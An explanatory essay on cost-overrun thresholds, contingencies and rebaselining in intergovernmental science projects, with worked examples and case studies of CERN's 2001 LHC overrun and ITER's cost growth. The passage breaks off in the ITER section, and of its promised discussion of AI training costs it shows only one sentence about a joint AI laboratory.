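# Cost-overrun limits and rebaselining in intergovernmental projects: the LHC in 2001, ITER, and what they imply for AI training costs

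## What states approve when they approve a project's cost

A cost-overrun limit sets in advance what happens if a project's cost exceeds a stated amount. Such limits matter most when several states pay for one facility that none would build alone, such as a particle accelerator, a fusion reactor or a family of satellites. The states approve a cost at the start, often many years before anyone can know the actual cost, and then share the bill.

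Cost increases are very common when building most research facilities, according to the European Commission's *Cost control and management issues of global research infrastructures* (2010), written by an expert group drawn largely from European laboratories and ministries. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, went over its approved cost in 2001. Members of the European Space Agency may leave some programmes once the cost has grown by a set percentage. Governments that founded a joint AI laboratory would need their own rule for cost increases, written for training costs that they expect to rise every year.

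### Who decides, and what each may do with the money

Partner states usually sit on a governing body that makes the main strategic decisions. Each state may have one vote, or the votes may be weighted, as the OECD's *Very Large Research Infrastructures* (2023) describes. A finance committee normally sits below that body, along with a director-general who runs the organisation day to day.

At CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory that built the Large Hadron Collider, the supreme decision-making body is the Council of member states (CERN, 2017). Under CERN's Financial Rules, the Council adopts a budget each year within a five-year plan, and it may vote separately on a project that is large enough. Under the *Financial Protocol Annexed to the Convention*, which dates from 1953, a proposal for extra spending does not count as approved until the Council has approved an estimate of that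 spending.

Delegates from CERN's twenty-five member states meet in the Finance Committee four times a year. The committee only makes recommendations to the Council on the budget, the five-year plan and the index for rising prices, but it decides on contracts above 750,000 Swiss francs itself. If the price of an approved contract looks likely to rise by more than 10 per cent, managers must get the committee's approval again, unless the rise comes only from the contract's own formula for adjusting the price for inflation.

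CERN's (2022) terms of reference for the committee require a double majority for a project outside the five-year plan. Two-thirds of all member states must support it, and those supporters must pay at least 70 per cent of the contributions of the states present and 51 per cent of all contributions. Abstentions count as votes against in the 70 per cent test, so a few large payers can block a project that most members want.

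Once the Council has adopted the budget, the Director-General may commit money and move it between activities within the total, but must report any major move. (The stricter 1953 protocol reserved transfers within the budget to the Finance Committee.) If the Council fails to adopt a budget in time, the Director-General may still commit money to multi-year projects that the Council has already approved, up to their cost to completion, which is the money still needed to finish them. Delaying the annual budget therefore does little to restrain a project that is under way, and the vote on the project's total matters much more.

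### An invented project of 1,000 million

Suppose ten states agree to build a laboratory with four experimental halls and open it at the end of the eighth year. They approve 1,000 million for it, in the prices of the year of approval. This total is the financial envelope, within which they will later set annual budgets. The baseline is the approved scope, schedule and cost against which they will measure progress. If the managers drop one hall to save money, they may stay within the envelope, but they have departed from the baseline.

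The engineers can specify 900 million of the work. The other 100 million is contingency, which the states approve in advance for costs nobody can yet specify. The reliability of the 900 million figure depends on how much design work supports it. The European Commission group wanted detailed design studies and technical trials of every critical component before final approval, even where these cost up to a tenth of the whole project. It also identified design changes made after approval as the most significant cause of past cost increases and delays.

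Now let prices rise by 2 per cent a year. After eight years, work that cost 1,000 million at approval costs 1,000 × 1.02⁸, or about 1,172 million. Nothing has gone wrong, and the laboratory is the same laboratory. (The figure assumes that the whole bill falls due at the end. If the project paid in equal instalments of work at the end of each year, it would hand over about 1,094 million, because the early bills would come at lower prices.)

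The states index the approved sum to price changes and do not treat the adjustment as an overrun. The CERN Council adopts each budget at current prices, then raises or lowers it using cost-variation indices that it has also approved. Without indexation, ordinary inflation of 2 per cent a year would push the hypothetical project past a 10 per cent limit after five years.

Then the ground under one hall turns out to be wetter than the surveys suggested, and the magnets are harder to make than expected. By the end of the fifth year the managers have used up the contingency. In approval-year prices, they have spent 600 million and the cost to completion is 550 million, so the forecast total is 1,150 million. That is real cost growth of 150 million beyond the project's envelope.

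| Million | Approval-year prices | Year-eight prices |
|---|---|---|
| Approved envelope | 1,000 | 1,171.7 |
| Real cost growth | 150 | 175.7 |
| Forecast total | 1,150 | 1,347.4 |
| Real growth as a share of the envelope | 15% | 15% |

A newspaper comparing the final bill with the cost first promised would report an overrun of 35 per cent. States with an indexed threshold would count only 15 per cent, which exceeds a limit of 10 per cent but not one of 20 per cent.

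The choice of index can change that result. If the prices of steel, magnets and skilled labour rise by 3 per cent a year while the agreed index rises by 2, the original design costs 1,267 million in year eight against an indexed envelope of 1,172 million. The states would record real cost growth of about 8 per cent even though nobody had redesigned or mismanaged the project.

The size of an overrun also depends on whether the sum it is measured from includes the contingency. The project is 15 per cent over the envelope, which includes it. But the work that the engineers priced at 900 million now costs 1,150 million, so states that left the contingency out would measure an overrun of 28 per cent. States therefore need to agree on that sum before a percentage limit on overruns means much.

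States can also contribute in kind, by supplying components or services instead of cash. Suppose one member promises magnets that the council values at 80 million, and its factories spend 120 million making them. If the agreed value stays fixed, that member pays the extra 40 million itself, and the amount never appears in the project's accounts. The European Commission group advised partners to agree beforehand how to value such contributions and how to adjust the values. It also wanted a sufficient share of contributions in cash, since a project cannot use in-kind contributions to pay unexpected bills.

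### Replacing the baseline

The ten states may decide that the old plan is no longer useful and approve a new one at the forecast cost of 1,150 million. This is called rebaselining. The managers then report against the new figure, so the reported overrun falls to zero.

There are good reasons to rebaseline a project. Engineers cannot plan their work around a schedule that everyone knows is impossible, and sometimes the funders themselves have changed the project. In 2008 GAO, which audits US federal spending for Congress, examined why agencies had rebaselined their IT projects. The most common reasons were changes in requirements, objectives or scope (55 per cent of projects) and changes in funding (44 per cent).

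Rebaselining can raise the limit. If states measure a 20 per cent threshold from the new baseline of 1,150 million, the cost can reach 1,380 million before the rule applies again, which is 38 per cent above what they first approved. A second rebaselining would raise the limit further. States can avoid this by measuring cumulative growth from the original envelope, but they have to write that into the rule.

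They also need accurate records. The comparable step in US contracting is an "overtarget baseline", whose budget always exceeds the original contract budget, according to GAO's *Overtarget Baselines and Schedules*. Managers who reset a baseline may keep the old variances (the gaps between plan and result) or adjust them. But under GAO's *Key Steps of the Overtarget Budget-Overtarget Schedule Process*, they may never alter the recorded actual cost, which must match the contractor's accounts. Later readers can therefore still work out what the project has cost.

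### Four responses to cost growth

When a project's forecast cost exceeds the approved sum, states can pay more, extend the schedule, cut the scope or leave. GAO tracks the first three at large US research facilities under construction, as cost increases, schedule increases and scope reductions. Leaving is an option because the project has several funders.

**Paying more** is the simplest. A state with a 20 per cent share of the invented project owes another 30 million in approval-year prices.

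**Cutting scope**, or descoping, keeps the total at 1,000 million. Saving 150 million at the start would have meant cutting 15 per cent of the project. At the end of year five, it means cutting 27 per cent of the remaining 550 million of work, because the managers cannot save anything on halls they have already finished.

**Stretching the schedule** avoids raising annual payments but usually raises the total cost. The original plan left 400 million for the last three years, or about 133 million a year. Suppose the states won't pay more than that in any year, and each year of delay adds 30 million for staff, rent and power. The laboratory then opens almost a year and a half late, and the delay adds about 44 million to the overrun, bringing the total to roughly 1,194 million.

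**Leaving** saves the state with a 20 per cent share at most 110 million, its share of the cost to completion. Anything it still owes on signed contracts reduces that saving. If the others continue with the same project, each must pay a quarter more towards the remaining work.

The arithmetic also explains why states want a rule before they begin. Suppose the finished laboratory is worth 1,100 million to its members. They would approve it at 1,000 million and refuse it at 1,150 million. But if they learn that it will cost 1,150 million only after spending 600 million, they should finish it, because they would be paying another 550 million for something worth 1,100 million. Both decisions are reasonable, yet the states end up with a project they would have refused had they known its true cost. Stopping saves less each year, so if a limit takes effect only late in construction, hardly any state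 will want to use it to stop the project.

Agreeing on terms beforehand also helps because at the start no state knows whether it will want to leave or be left with the bill. The European Commission group recommended a founding document that sets out what the partners must do if scope, schedule or cost departs from plan, including an exit clause that also protects the partners who stay. The OECD likewise suggests that negotiators agree on concrete steps for specific events, such as a partner wanting to withdraw.

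The OECD also argues that a strong but rigid agreement can become a liability when a project needs a major change. States have more flexibility under a rule that sets when they must make a decision than under one that dictates the outcome.

### Ceilings, thresholds and contingencies

People often use "limit" for three different devices. The first is a ceiling, a sum that the project may not exceed. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research, applies something close to this when it builds major facilities. Under the No Cost Overrun Policy in NSF's *Research Infrastructure Guide* (2025), the estimate at the preliminary design stage must include enough contingency for all foreseeable risks, and the project must absorb any further cost increase by reducing scope. The policy covers construction but not design or operations. A ceiling protects the funders' budgets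 but can leave them with a less capable facility. It also gives project teams a reason to request a generous sum at the outset, which is partly what NSF intends.

An overrun threshold is an amount or percentage of cost growth that triggers a further step, though work may continue beyond it. The step can be a notice, a review, a new decision or a right to leave the project, and these differ in force. For example, US law requires the head of the National Science Foundation to notify the appropriations committees of Congress in writing within 30 days when there is reasonable cause to believe that the cost of a project costing more than 75 million dollars has grown by 10 per cent or more. The notice must give the reasons and a new estimate, but it does not oblige Congress to vote. A threshold becomes a control point only if the project cannot properly continue without a new decision by the states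 that pay for it.

A contingency lets managers spend more without going back to the states. The European Commission group wanted partners to agree on its size, its purpose and the terms for releasing it before construction starts, and to let management draw on a reserve within set limits. Larger releases can go to a finance committee. If the director-general controls a large contingency, the council may not hear of serious problems until the money has been spent, while a very small one means that even minor problems, such as a defective pump, must go to the member governments. The group also thought it essential to keep cost estimates from potential suppliers, who might otherwise set their bids to match.

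One project can have all three. The ten states might let the director-general and the finance committee release the 100 million of contingency, require a council vote once the forecast passes 1,100 million, and forbid any total above 1,200 million, all in approval-year prices. The council would then have to vote at the end of year five, when the forecast is 1,150 million. If it chose to stretch the schedule, the project would finish about 6 million below its ceiling.

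## The LHC overrun of 2001 and the CERN Council's response

CERN built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in a tunnel under the French–Swiss border to collide protons at higher energies than any other accelerator. The CERN Council approved the project in 1994 and in 1996 set its budget at 2.6 billion Swiss francs, with no contingency.

The Council also cut CERN's budget by about 900 million francs when it settled the LHC's finances. Roger Cashmore, CERN's research director for colliders, called the cut "an extra present" in Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001). Germany had pushed hardest for savings. CERN staff warned that the budget was draconian but accepted voluntary pay cuts to help the laboratory stay within it.

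The 900 million cut reduced the staff and money available to CERN as a whole, and did not come out of the 2.6 billion LHC budget, which paid for the collider's materials. CERN was relying on its general budget to cover some LHC costs outside the 2.6 billion, and the cut made that harder.

### How CERN discovered the overrun

As late as December 2000, LHC orders were going out on schedule and within budget, according to *CERN in the year 2000*, Director-General Luciano Maiani's status report to the CERN Council (Maiani, 2000). In June 2001 Maiani told the Council that CERN had awarded contracts for about 70 per cent of the LHC's total cost and had paid 30 per cent. He also gave 1 April 2006 as the date of the first collisions, and CERN counted down to it in the title of its press release, *1754 Days to the LHC and counting!* (2001).

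These figures showed how many contracts CERN had placed and at what price. But a contract placed at the estimated price can still cost more later if the contractor meets bad ground or claims for extra work. In his slides that June, *Talk to the Staff*, Maiani (2001) reported that contracts were within the estimates but that work on site was already overrunning, particularly the civil engineering. He also warned that the laboratory's medium-term plan had no money for the LHC's computing infrastructure. Even without these costs, the draft budget for 2002 put spending about 96 million francs above income.

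In March, CERN began a bottom-up review of the collider's cost, in which each group projected what its own part would cost to finish. The groups completed the review by the end of August. Meanwhile, companies bidding to assemble the superconducting magnets quoted prices that were also higher than CERN had expected.

Managers took the results to the Finance Committee in late September, then to the Committee of Council, where delegates prepare the Council's decisions. The chairman's summary, which Maiani reprinted in CERN's *Message from the Director General Final costs to completion of LHC* (2001), put the likely final cost about 20 per cent above the 1996 budget. Delegates asked Maiani to return in November with a fuller report and options for containing the cost.

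The overrun came to 850 million francs. Physics Today listed the main items:

| Item | Million Swiss francs |
|---|---|
| Magnet assembly | 180 |
| Unplanned magnet prototypes | 150 |
| Outside contractors | 150 |
| Computing | 120 |
| Cavern for the CMS experiment | 70 |
| Shortfall in money from non-member states | 50 |
| Higher CERN contribution to the detectors | 50 |
| Smaller items (the remainder) | 80 |
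| **Total** | **850** |

The magnets account for 330 million of this, or almost two-fifths. People close to the matter told Physics Today that the magnet makers had inflated their prices. Some of the other items have little to do with engineering, such as the 50 million in income that CERN had expected from non-member states and did not get.

### Why the percentages differed

Maiani described the overrun as about 18 per cent. He counted only the 480 million francs of extra cost for items in the original LHC budget, and 480 divided by 2,600 is 18.5 per cent. CERN had meant to pay the other 370 million francs from its general budget. If those are included, the overrun is 850 divided by 2,600, or about 33 per cent.

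The 20 per cent figure comes from the preliminary estimate in September. *Collider costs shake CERN* (Physics World, 2001) reports that the accelerator's price had risen from 2.6 to 3.1 billion francs, also an increase of about 20 per cent. With the detectors and computing included, it puts the total increase at roughly 700 million francs, or about 25 per cent.

All these percentages are defensible, but 33 per cent comes closest to what the overrun meant for the member states, because they were paying for both the LHC budget and the general budget. Under a rule requiring a new decision at 20 per cent, the project would have stayed below the threshold on Maiani's count but gone far past it on the full count.

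CERN had no such rule. The Council learned of the overrun because managers had carried out a review and reported the result.

### December 2001: a contract, a freeze and a committee

The Council met on 14 December 2001 and approved the contract for the LHC's dipole magnets, which bend the proton beams around the ring. This was the last major contract for the accelerator, according to CERN (2001). The laboratory planned to award it in March, once it knew when the superconducting cable for the magnets would arrive.

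At the same meeting the Council agreed to Maiani's proposal for an External Review Committee, chaired by Robert Aymar, then director of the international fusion project ITER. The committee was to examine the accelerator, the experimental areas, CERN's share of the detectors and its non-LHC research. The Council approved the last big purchase before the reviewers started work. Waiting for them would have held up the magnets, and Maiani had told Physics Today that a delay to ease the finances "would not be acceptable".

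The Council also approved a budget of 1,060 million francs for 2002 but froze 5 per cent of it, or 53 million, in the materials budget. It would decide in March whether to release the money, after seeing how managers proposed to bring the budget into line with new medium-term and long-term plans. The frozen sum could cover only about 6 per cent of the overrun, but it gave the Council leverage, since managers had to return within three months with a plan the delegates could accept.

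Aymar chose eight members from the member states' nominees. They included physicists, a French finance ministry official and John Peoples of Fermilab, the American particle-physics laboratory. Over five months the committee held six plenary sessions of two or three days each. Smaller groups interviewed people at every level of CERN. Aymar told the CERN Bulletin, in *A view from outside*, that the members also listened to staff who approached them unofficially.

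At the same time, Maiani started his own inquiry. He set up five internal task forces to look for savings and better ways to manage money, and appointed a programme controller. He had also moved 33.5 million francs from other activities to the LHC in the 2002 budget.

### The plan of 2002

In March, managers presented the Council with a preliminary plan that they estimated could save about 500 million francs over eight years, according to Physics Today's *CERN Outlines Plan to Pay for LHC* (2002). They would run the Super Proton Synchrotron, one of CERN's older accelerators, for fewer hours, spend less on industry contracts, and reduce visiting fellowships and research on future accelerators. Starting the LHC later would save some computing costs, and CERN would cover the rest by finishing its payments in 2010 instead of 2008.

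The Council released 20 million of the 53 million francs. Ian Halliday, who represented the United Kingdom, said the proposed savings were only a third to a half of what CERN would need to build the collider on schedule. About 1,200 staff demonstrated outside during the meeting. They criticised the managers too, but thought the member states should help pay.

The External Review Committee delivered its final report in June. It found the LHC's design excellent and expected the machine to reach its specifications. But it also found "serious weaknesses" in how CERN controlled costs, managed contracts and reported its finances, which CERN (2002) acknowledged when it announced the results. The committee made roughly 20 recommendations, including two changes to the accounts.

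One measure was to adopt earned-value reporting, which compares money spent with the planned cost of the work actually finished. Suppose managers planned to spend 100 million francs by June and have spent exactly that, but have finished only the work that was supposed to cost 80 million. A report on spending alone would show no problem, but an earned-value report would show that they are 20 million over the planned cost of that work. CERN's statements about contracts awarded and bills paid could not have revealed this kind of overrun.

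The other change was to count staff salaries in a project's cost, which CERN had never done. Aymar explained in Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002) that leaving salaries out distorted decisions about whether to do a job in-house. For example, a job that needs 6 million francs of materials and 6 million of staff time costs 12 million, but a manager who sees only the materials will think it cheaper than a contractor's bid of 10 million.

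The Council accepted the committee's recommendations on 21 June and released the remaining 33 million francs. According to its statement, it also set up a group to work out how to introduce an independent audit committee (CERN, 2002). It approved spending of 1,217 million francs for 2003 and asked managers to present a revised version of the 1996 financial framework in December.

On 13 December 2002 the Council unanimously endorsed that revision, the Baseline Plan for 2003–2010. It fixed budgets for completing the LHC and CERN's share of the detectors, and this time the budgets covered personnel as well as materials and included a contingency (CERN, 2002). The collider was now due to start in April 2007. At the same session the Council named Aymar to succeed Maiani from January 2004.

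This was a rebaselining, and the new baseline is difficult to compare with the old one because it includes salaries and the old one did not. It would be larger even if the project's cost had not changed. To measure total growth since 1996, one would have to subtract staff costs from the new figure or add them to the original.

Five days later the European Investment Bank, the European Union's long-term lender, announced a loan of 300 million euros for the final phase of construction. The Council had foreseen a loan when it approved the LHC's finances in 1996, according to CERN (2002), so this one was not purely a response to the overrun. But it came when CERN badly needed to spread its payments over more years.

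### Drawing on the contingency

CERN also needed a procedure for releasing money from the new contingency. According to CERN's *LHC Contingency* (2002), the Finance Committee took note of a proposal in November 2002, and the Committee of Council was then to recommend it to the Council for approval. The agenda for the Committee of Council's December meeting, CERN's *CC 255* (2002), listed the contingency separately from the Baseline Plan.

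Managers then reported to the Finance Committee each year on the state of the fund and asked it to approve a transfer from the fund to the LHC's cost to completion. They first requested 24.9 million francs, in CERN's *LHC Contingency* (2003). In further papers with the same title, they requested 21.2 million in 2004, 33.2 million in 2005 and 21.8 million in 2006.

The four requests add up to 101.1 million francs. If the committee approved them all and nobody added money to the reserve, the reserve must have held at least that much at the start. That is less than an eighth of the 850 million franc overrun of 2001, so the reserve could not have covered a second overrun of the same size.

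The procedure solved the problem of surprise, because delegates now heard every year how much of the reserve the managers wanted to use, while there was still time to ask why. It did less to give delegates control over the spending itself. If the committee had refused a transfer, the managers would still have had to pay for the work or cut something else.

### Who bore the cost

The member states mostly did not pay more. An early appeal for a 4 per cent increase in contributions went badly, although delegates seemed open to a smaller increase. By the spring of 2002, only Switzerland had offered help, in the form of a 90 million franc advance on its future contributions.

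CERN's other research lost the most. CERN moved 500 million francs to the LHC and planned to shut down the Proton Synchrotron and the Super Proton Synchrotron for the whole of 2005. It continued only minimal work on CLIC, a design for a future collider. Friedrich Dydak, a CERN physicist, pointed out that only half of particle physicists wanted to do LHC physics. He thought a delay to the LHC would be acceptable if the other half had something to work on in the meantime.

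Staff had to change jobs, and some engineers and technicians moved from the older accelerators to the LHC. Staff had accepted pay cuts in the 1990s, but one physicist told Physics Today that this time there was little will to sacrifice more "to bail out bad managers".

The schedule slipped by a year from the date Maiani had announced in June 2001. Physics Today called it a two-year delay, counting from an earlier target of 2005. The budget was not the only cause, because the magnet makers were also running late.

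**Later budgets** had to cover the rest, because CERN extended payments to 2010 and borrowed. Part of the bill would therefore fall due in years when CERN also had to run the collider. In June 2005 it failed to win approval for a budget held at the previous level. It expected a deficit of around 1 billion francs by the end of 2006, and CERN (2005) recorded concern about how it would repay the money once the LHC was operating.

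The member states therefore kept their contributions down, and CERN covered the overrun by doing less research and by using money that would otherwise have been available later.

### Was the 1996 cut to blame?

CERN's managers traced the overrun to 1996. Cashmore said they had to build a new high-technology accelerator with fewer people and less money. Maiani called the overrun part of the normal fight of a big new project.

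Delegates blamed the managers. Hermann Schunck, a vice-president of the Council from Germany's research ministry, said the managers had shown by starting new programmes that they did not take the tight budget seriously. Halliday doubted that CERN had ever had the money and people for one of these programmes, a neutrino beam aimed at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. He also asked why nobody had warned the delegates earlier.

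Aymar's committee found some truth in both accounts. In his interim report to the Council, Aymar said that the crisis went back to a 9.3 per cent budget cut made when the Council approved the LHC, and that nobody had planned realistically for the cut's consequences or for the machine's size and complexity. But according to Physics Today, the final report put the blame squarely on the managers. Aymar told the CERN Bulletin that staff had wanted the physics and technology to be as perfect as possible and had not thought enough about cost. He also said CERN had failed to give the LHC priority after 1996, partly because its existing experiments were going so well.

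The managers' strongest evidence is that the budget had no contingency. Maiani later wrote that the LHC's predecessor, the Large Electron Positron collider (LEP), had gone over budget by a similar percentage. States that approved a harder project without any reserve could hardly have expected it to stay within budget. Yet a contingency of 10 per cent, or 260 million francs, would have covered only about half of the 480 million franc overrun on the LHC budget itself, and covering all of it would have required a reserve of more than 18 per cent.

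But Maiani's comparison with LEP also counts against the managers. They had seen an overrun of this kind before and still accepted the 1996 terms, so they needed to watch costs more closely than usual and drop lower priorities early.

Halliday's complaint about the lack of warning is only partly fair. By June 2001 Maiani had said openly that civil engineering was overrunning and that computing had no funding. The CMS cavern and computing account for 190 million of the 850 million francs. The much larger problems with magnets and contractors came as a surprise because CERN was not measuring its costs in a way that would have revealed them. The 1996 cut explains much of why CERN had no money to absorb the overrun, but not why managers took so long to find it.

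### Could the Council have stopped the project?

The Council had the authority to refuse the dipole contract in December 2001, and without dipoles there would have been no collider. Whether refusing would have been sensible depends on how much money it would have saved.

By June 2001, CERN had committed about 70 per cent of the LHC's cost and paid 30 per cent. If both shares refer to the original 2.6 billion francs, CERN had committed 1.82 billion and paid 0.78 billion. The forecast total had risen to 3.45 billion, so on that assumption CERN still had 2.67 billion to pay, slightly more than the states had originally agreed to pay for the whole machine.

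If CERN had to honour the contracts it had signed, it would still have owed 1.04 billion francs, so stopping would have saved at most 1.63 billion of that. In practice it would have saved less, because CERN had already spent some of the 850 million on prototypes. It might have saved more if suppliers had agreed to cancel their contracts for less. In 1996 the states had thought a working collider worth at least 2.6 billion. Unless they had changed their minds about the physics, paying another 1.63 billion to get one was a reasonable decision.

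There were other reasons to continue. CERN had closed LEP and was almost done removing it from the tunnel to make room for the LHC, so there was no working collider to go back to. The LHC took up more than 70 per cent of the laboratory's resources. Japan and the United States were making magnets for it, and Russia had already delivered hundreds.

No delegate quoted at the time called for cancellation. Schunck said everyone involved would try not to endanger the LHC. He contrasted the project with the Superconducting Super Collider, an accelerator that the United States had cancelled in 1993.

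So the Council could legally have stopped the project, but it had little reason to. In practice, it could refuse more money and decide what CERN would give up instead. It did this with some success, and within a year it had obtained new accounts, an outside review and a large transfer of resources to the LHC. It would have had more choice if the bottom-up review had come before CERN committed most of the money.

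### Maiani's case for absolute sums

In May 2002, Maiani argued in *Changing the culture of big science* that an 18 per cent overrun did not seem excessive for such a complex machine and was comparable to LEP's. But the LHC cost three times as much as LEP, so he concluded that large projects must measure contingency "in absolute and not percentage terms".

His point is clearer when the overrun is compared with CERN's annual budget. The 480 million francs that Maiani counted came to about 45 per cent of the 2002 budget, and the full 850 million to about 80 per cent. On a machine costing a third as much, an 18 per cent overrun would have been about 160 million, or 15 per cent of that budget. A laboratory might find 160 million by postponing purchases and delaying a few experiments, but it can't find 850 million that way.

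The same reasoning applies to overrun thresholds. Suppose a council reviews any project that goes 10 per cent over budget. It would review a machine a third of the LHC's price once the overrun reached about 87 million francs, but the LHC only at 260 million. If the council thought the laboratory could absorb no more than 87 million, it would have to set the LHC's threshold at 3.3 per cent.

On a large project, a limit set at a very low percentage could trigger reviews over ordinary uncertainty, because engineers' estimating errors tend to grow with the size of the project. A fixed sum would need indexing for inflation, and would most sensibly be based on the funders' annual budgets and how much of that money could be reallocated.

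Maiani's argument is therefore better as advice about reserves than as a reason to abandon percentages. A percentage helps in judging how good an estimate was, but not whether the people paying can afford the error. For example, the 18 per cent he used left out 370 million francs that CERN also had to find.

### Cost reviews for the High-Luminosity LHC

The High-Luminosity LHC, CERN's next big upgrade to the collider, will produce many more collisions. Its record offers some evidence about whether the reforms lasted. In March 2015 CERN held a first cost and schedule review of this upgrade and a related one to the accelerators that feed the LHC. *HL-LHC Cost and Schedule Review preparation*, by Bejar Alonso and Delille, explained that the reviewers were members of CERN's Machine Advisory Committee and other experts. The project was already the main reason CERN expected a cumulative budget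 deficit in the years to 2025.

According to CERN's *2nd MAC cost review* (2016), the panel had to judge whether the project's cost and schedule were still within its original intent. The panel also considered how the managers traced and validated changes. CERN could have usefully asked these questions about the LHC before 2001.

CERN's *Report from the November Cost & Schedule Review* describes how a later panel of reviewers supported raising the estimated final cost from 950.0 to 989.1 million francs, or about 4 per cent. The increase was for extra equipment to reduce technical risks, including devices to control the proton beam and dispose of it safely. The Machine Advisory Committee had supported these additions at the previous review. An outside panel of accelerator experts can judge well whether a machine needs better protection, but it may be less inclined than a finance ministry to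 ask whether the states should pay for it.

Vandoni's later presentation, *HL-LHC Budget & Schedule management*, put the budget at completion higher, at 1,087.9 million francs, with 953.0 million funded by CERN and 134.9 million supplied in kind by outside partners. The most recent review at the time had endorsed an increase of 14.2 million. The new total is 10 per cent above the earlier 989.1 million, but the two figures may treat in-kind contributions differently, so some of the gap may not be cost growth.

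CERN has continued the reviews. The panel for the eighth, in November 2024, came from accelerator laboratories and universities in Europe, the United States and China. Unlike Aymar's committee, it had no member from a finance ministry. CERN asked the panel to assess changes in scope, schedule and cost since the year before, according to *HL-LHC Cost and Schedule Review* (2024). The main concern was that the shutdown for installing the upgrade was on course to last 51.5 months instead of the planned 47, according to CERN's *Outcomes of the 8th HL-LHC Cost & Schedule Review*, and the project team was looking for ways to shorten it.

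The member states also receive the findings. CERN's *Two-hundred-and-twenty-fifth session of the Council* (2025) records that the Council heard the conclusions of that year's review in December 2025. Delegates in 2001 had no comparable series of outside cost reviews to consult when Maiani told them about the overrun.

They still need to read the annual figures carefully, because spending below budget can reflect delays as well as savings. CERN spent 119.7 million francs on the upgrade in 2025, against a revised budget of 130.3 million, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). Across the laboratory, however, CERN postponed about 67 million francs of materials spending to later years, including some for the upgrade, and actually saved about 1.9 million.

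## ITER from the 2006 agreement to the 2010 baseline

Robert Aymar was directing ITER when CERN asked him to review the LHC's costs. ITER is an experimental reactor at Cadarache in southern France, meant to show that nuclear fusion could be a practical source of energy. Its seven members signed the founding treaty in November 2006, relying on a cost estimate from 2001. By the end of 2008 the European Commission was warning EU governments that the estimate was much too low.

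ITER's members are China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), through which the European Union takes part. Euratom is the host and pays five-elevenths of the construction cost, or about 45 per cent, and France covers a fifth of that. The other six pay one-eleventh each, or about 9 per cent, according to the European Commission's *Status of the ITER Project* (2010).

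### What the Council decides

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) created the ITER Organization to build and run the reactor, and put a Council of the members in charge. The Council sets the total budget for each phase of the project, on a proposal from the Director-General. All seven members must agree to that total and to any change in how they share the cost. A single member can therefore block an increase, unlike at CERN, where a large enough majority can approve a project over the others' objections.

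The annual budget is easier to pass. The members try to reach consensus, and if they fail, they vote, with each member's votes reflecting its contribution.

When the Council sets the total, it also sets "allowable ranges for adjustment" for the yearly updates to the plan. If the range were 5 per cent, a weighted vote could approve an update that added 4 per cent to the total, but one that added 6 per cent would presumably need all seven members to agree. These ranges are the closest thing in the Agreement to an overrun threshold, but the Agreement gives no figure for them, and none of its 29 articles makes a vote, a review or a right to leave depend on a percentage of cost growth.

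The members could still add such a clause, but every one of them would have to ratify the amendment.

### What a member saves by leaving

A member can give notice of withdrawal only after the Agreement has been in force for ten years. It came into force on 24 October 2007, so no member could give notice before October 2017, and a withdrawal takes effect only at the end of the following financial year. Euratom cannot withdraw because it is the host. Its membership could end only if all the parties agreed to end the project, and they would have to ensure there was enough money to dismantle the reactor.

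A member that leaves still owes its full contribution to construction, so leaving can save it only costs that come after construction. If it leaves once the reactor is running, it also owes its share of the cost of dismantling the reactor.

The 2001 estimates put construction at 5,073 million euros, and 20 years of operation followed by deactivation and decommissioning at 5,658 million, both in 2001 prices. Euratom pays 34 per cent of the later costs, and the other six members pay an average of 11 per cent each. A member with an average share that left just before the reactor started would save about 622 million euros and still owe 461 million for construction. If construction costs doubled, it would owe 922 million, but leaving would save it no more than before.

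So the right to leave gives no protection against a construction overrun, whereas some European Space Agency programmes let members leave because of one.

### Why ITER has no single price

Members contribute about 65 per cent of the construction value as components and services, and the rest in cash. Each has a domestic agency that orders the components from industry. The European one is Fusion for Energy, in Barcelona.

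The members agree beforehand what each component is worth. They express its value in the ITER Unit of Account (IUA), which only ITER uses, and every year they update the rate for converting it into euros. In 2010 one IUA was worth 1,552.24 euros, according to the ITER Organization's *2010 Financial Statements*.

As with the magnets in the invented project, a supplier's extra costs stay out of the shared accounts. Suppose one member promises vacuum pumps valued at 50,000 IUA, or 77.6 million euros at the 2010 rate, and its agency ends up paying twice that. If the conversion rate has not changed, the two sets of accounts look like this:

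| Million euros | ITER's accounts | The member's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| Final cost | 77.6 | 155.2 |
| Overrun | 0 | 77.6 |

When a member delivers pumps with an agreed value of 50,000 ITER Units of Account (IUA), ITER credits it with that amount, regardless of what the member spent. If a second member spends 60 million euros making pumps of the same agreed value, ITER records that both have contributed the same amount. Cost growth measured in IUA would therefore be zero even if every component in the reactor doubled in cost.

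According to their notes, the accounts "do not reflect the actual costs incurred by the Domestic Agencies". The Agreement does not oblige members to publish those costs. The accounts also lag behind the work, because ITER credits members for a component only as its maker reaches agreed milestones. By the end of 2010, the ITER Organization had credited members with 42 million euros of components, compared with 345 million in cash.

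The arrangement lets governments spend most of their money with their own industries, and the member that chooses a supplier bears the cost of choosing badly. No member has to pay more because another member's magnets were expensive. But Europe supplies the buildings and several major parts that the project needs early, so if those are late, everyone else has to wait.

The drawback is that nobody can calculate the total cost. The European Commission's *ITER status and possible way forward* (2010) concedes in a footnote that the final cost of the whole machine "will not be known", because each party will have its own cost increases.

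### How the European share grew

The European Union, Japan and Russia, then the only parties, prepared the 2001 estimate from the design team's specifications. The estimate for construction was 5.9 billion euros in 2008 prices, with Europe's share at 2.7 billion. The Agreement's preamble describes the design used for the estimate as "detailed, complete and fully integrated". By 2010 the Commission was describing the same design as generic and not detailed enough for companies to bid on.

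Engineers kept reviewing the design after the members signed the agreement. In 2010, Denmark's science ministry (Ministeriet for Videnskab, Teknologi og Udvikling) told the Danish parliament about 80 design changes and a substantial rise in construction costs.

In 2008 an expert group led by R. Toschi examined what Europe's components would cost. It attributed more than half of the increase since 2001, on average, to causes within the project, such as design changes and quality assurance. The rest came from factors that would affect any similar construction project, such as more expensive raw materials and labour. The Commission also blamed the growth from three parties to seven, which made it harder to fit their parts together, and admitted that the 2001 estimates had been "rough and tight".

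Fusion for Energy presented new figures in March 2010:

| Million euros, 2008 prices | 2001 estimate | 2010 estimate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components in kind | 1,735 | 5,128 | 196% |
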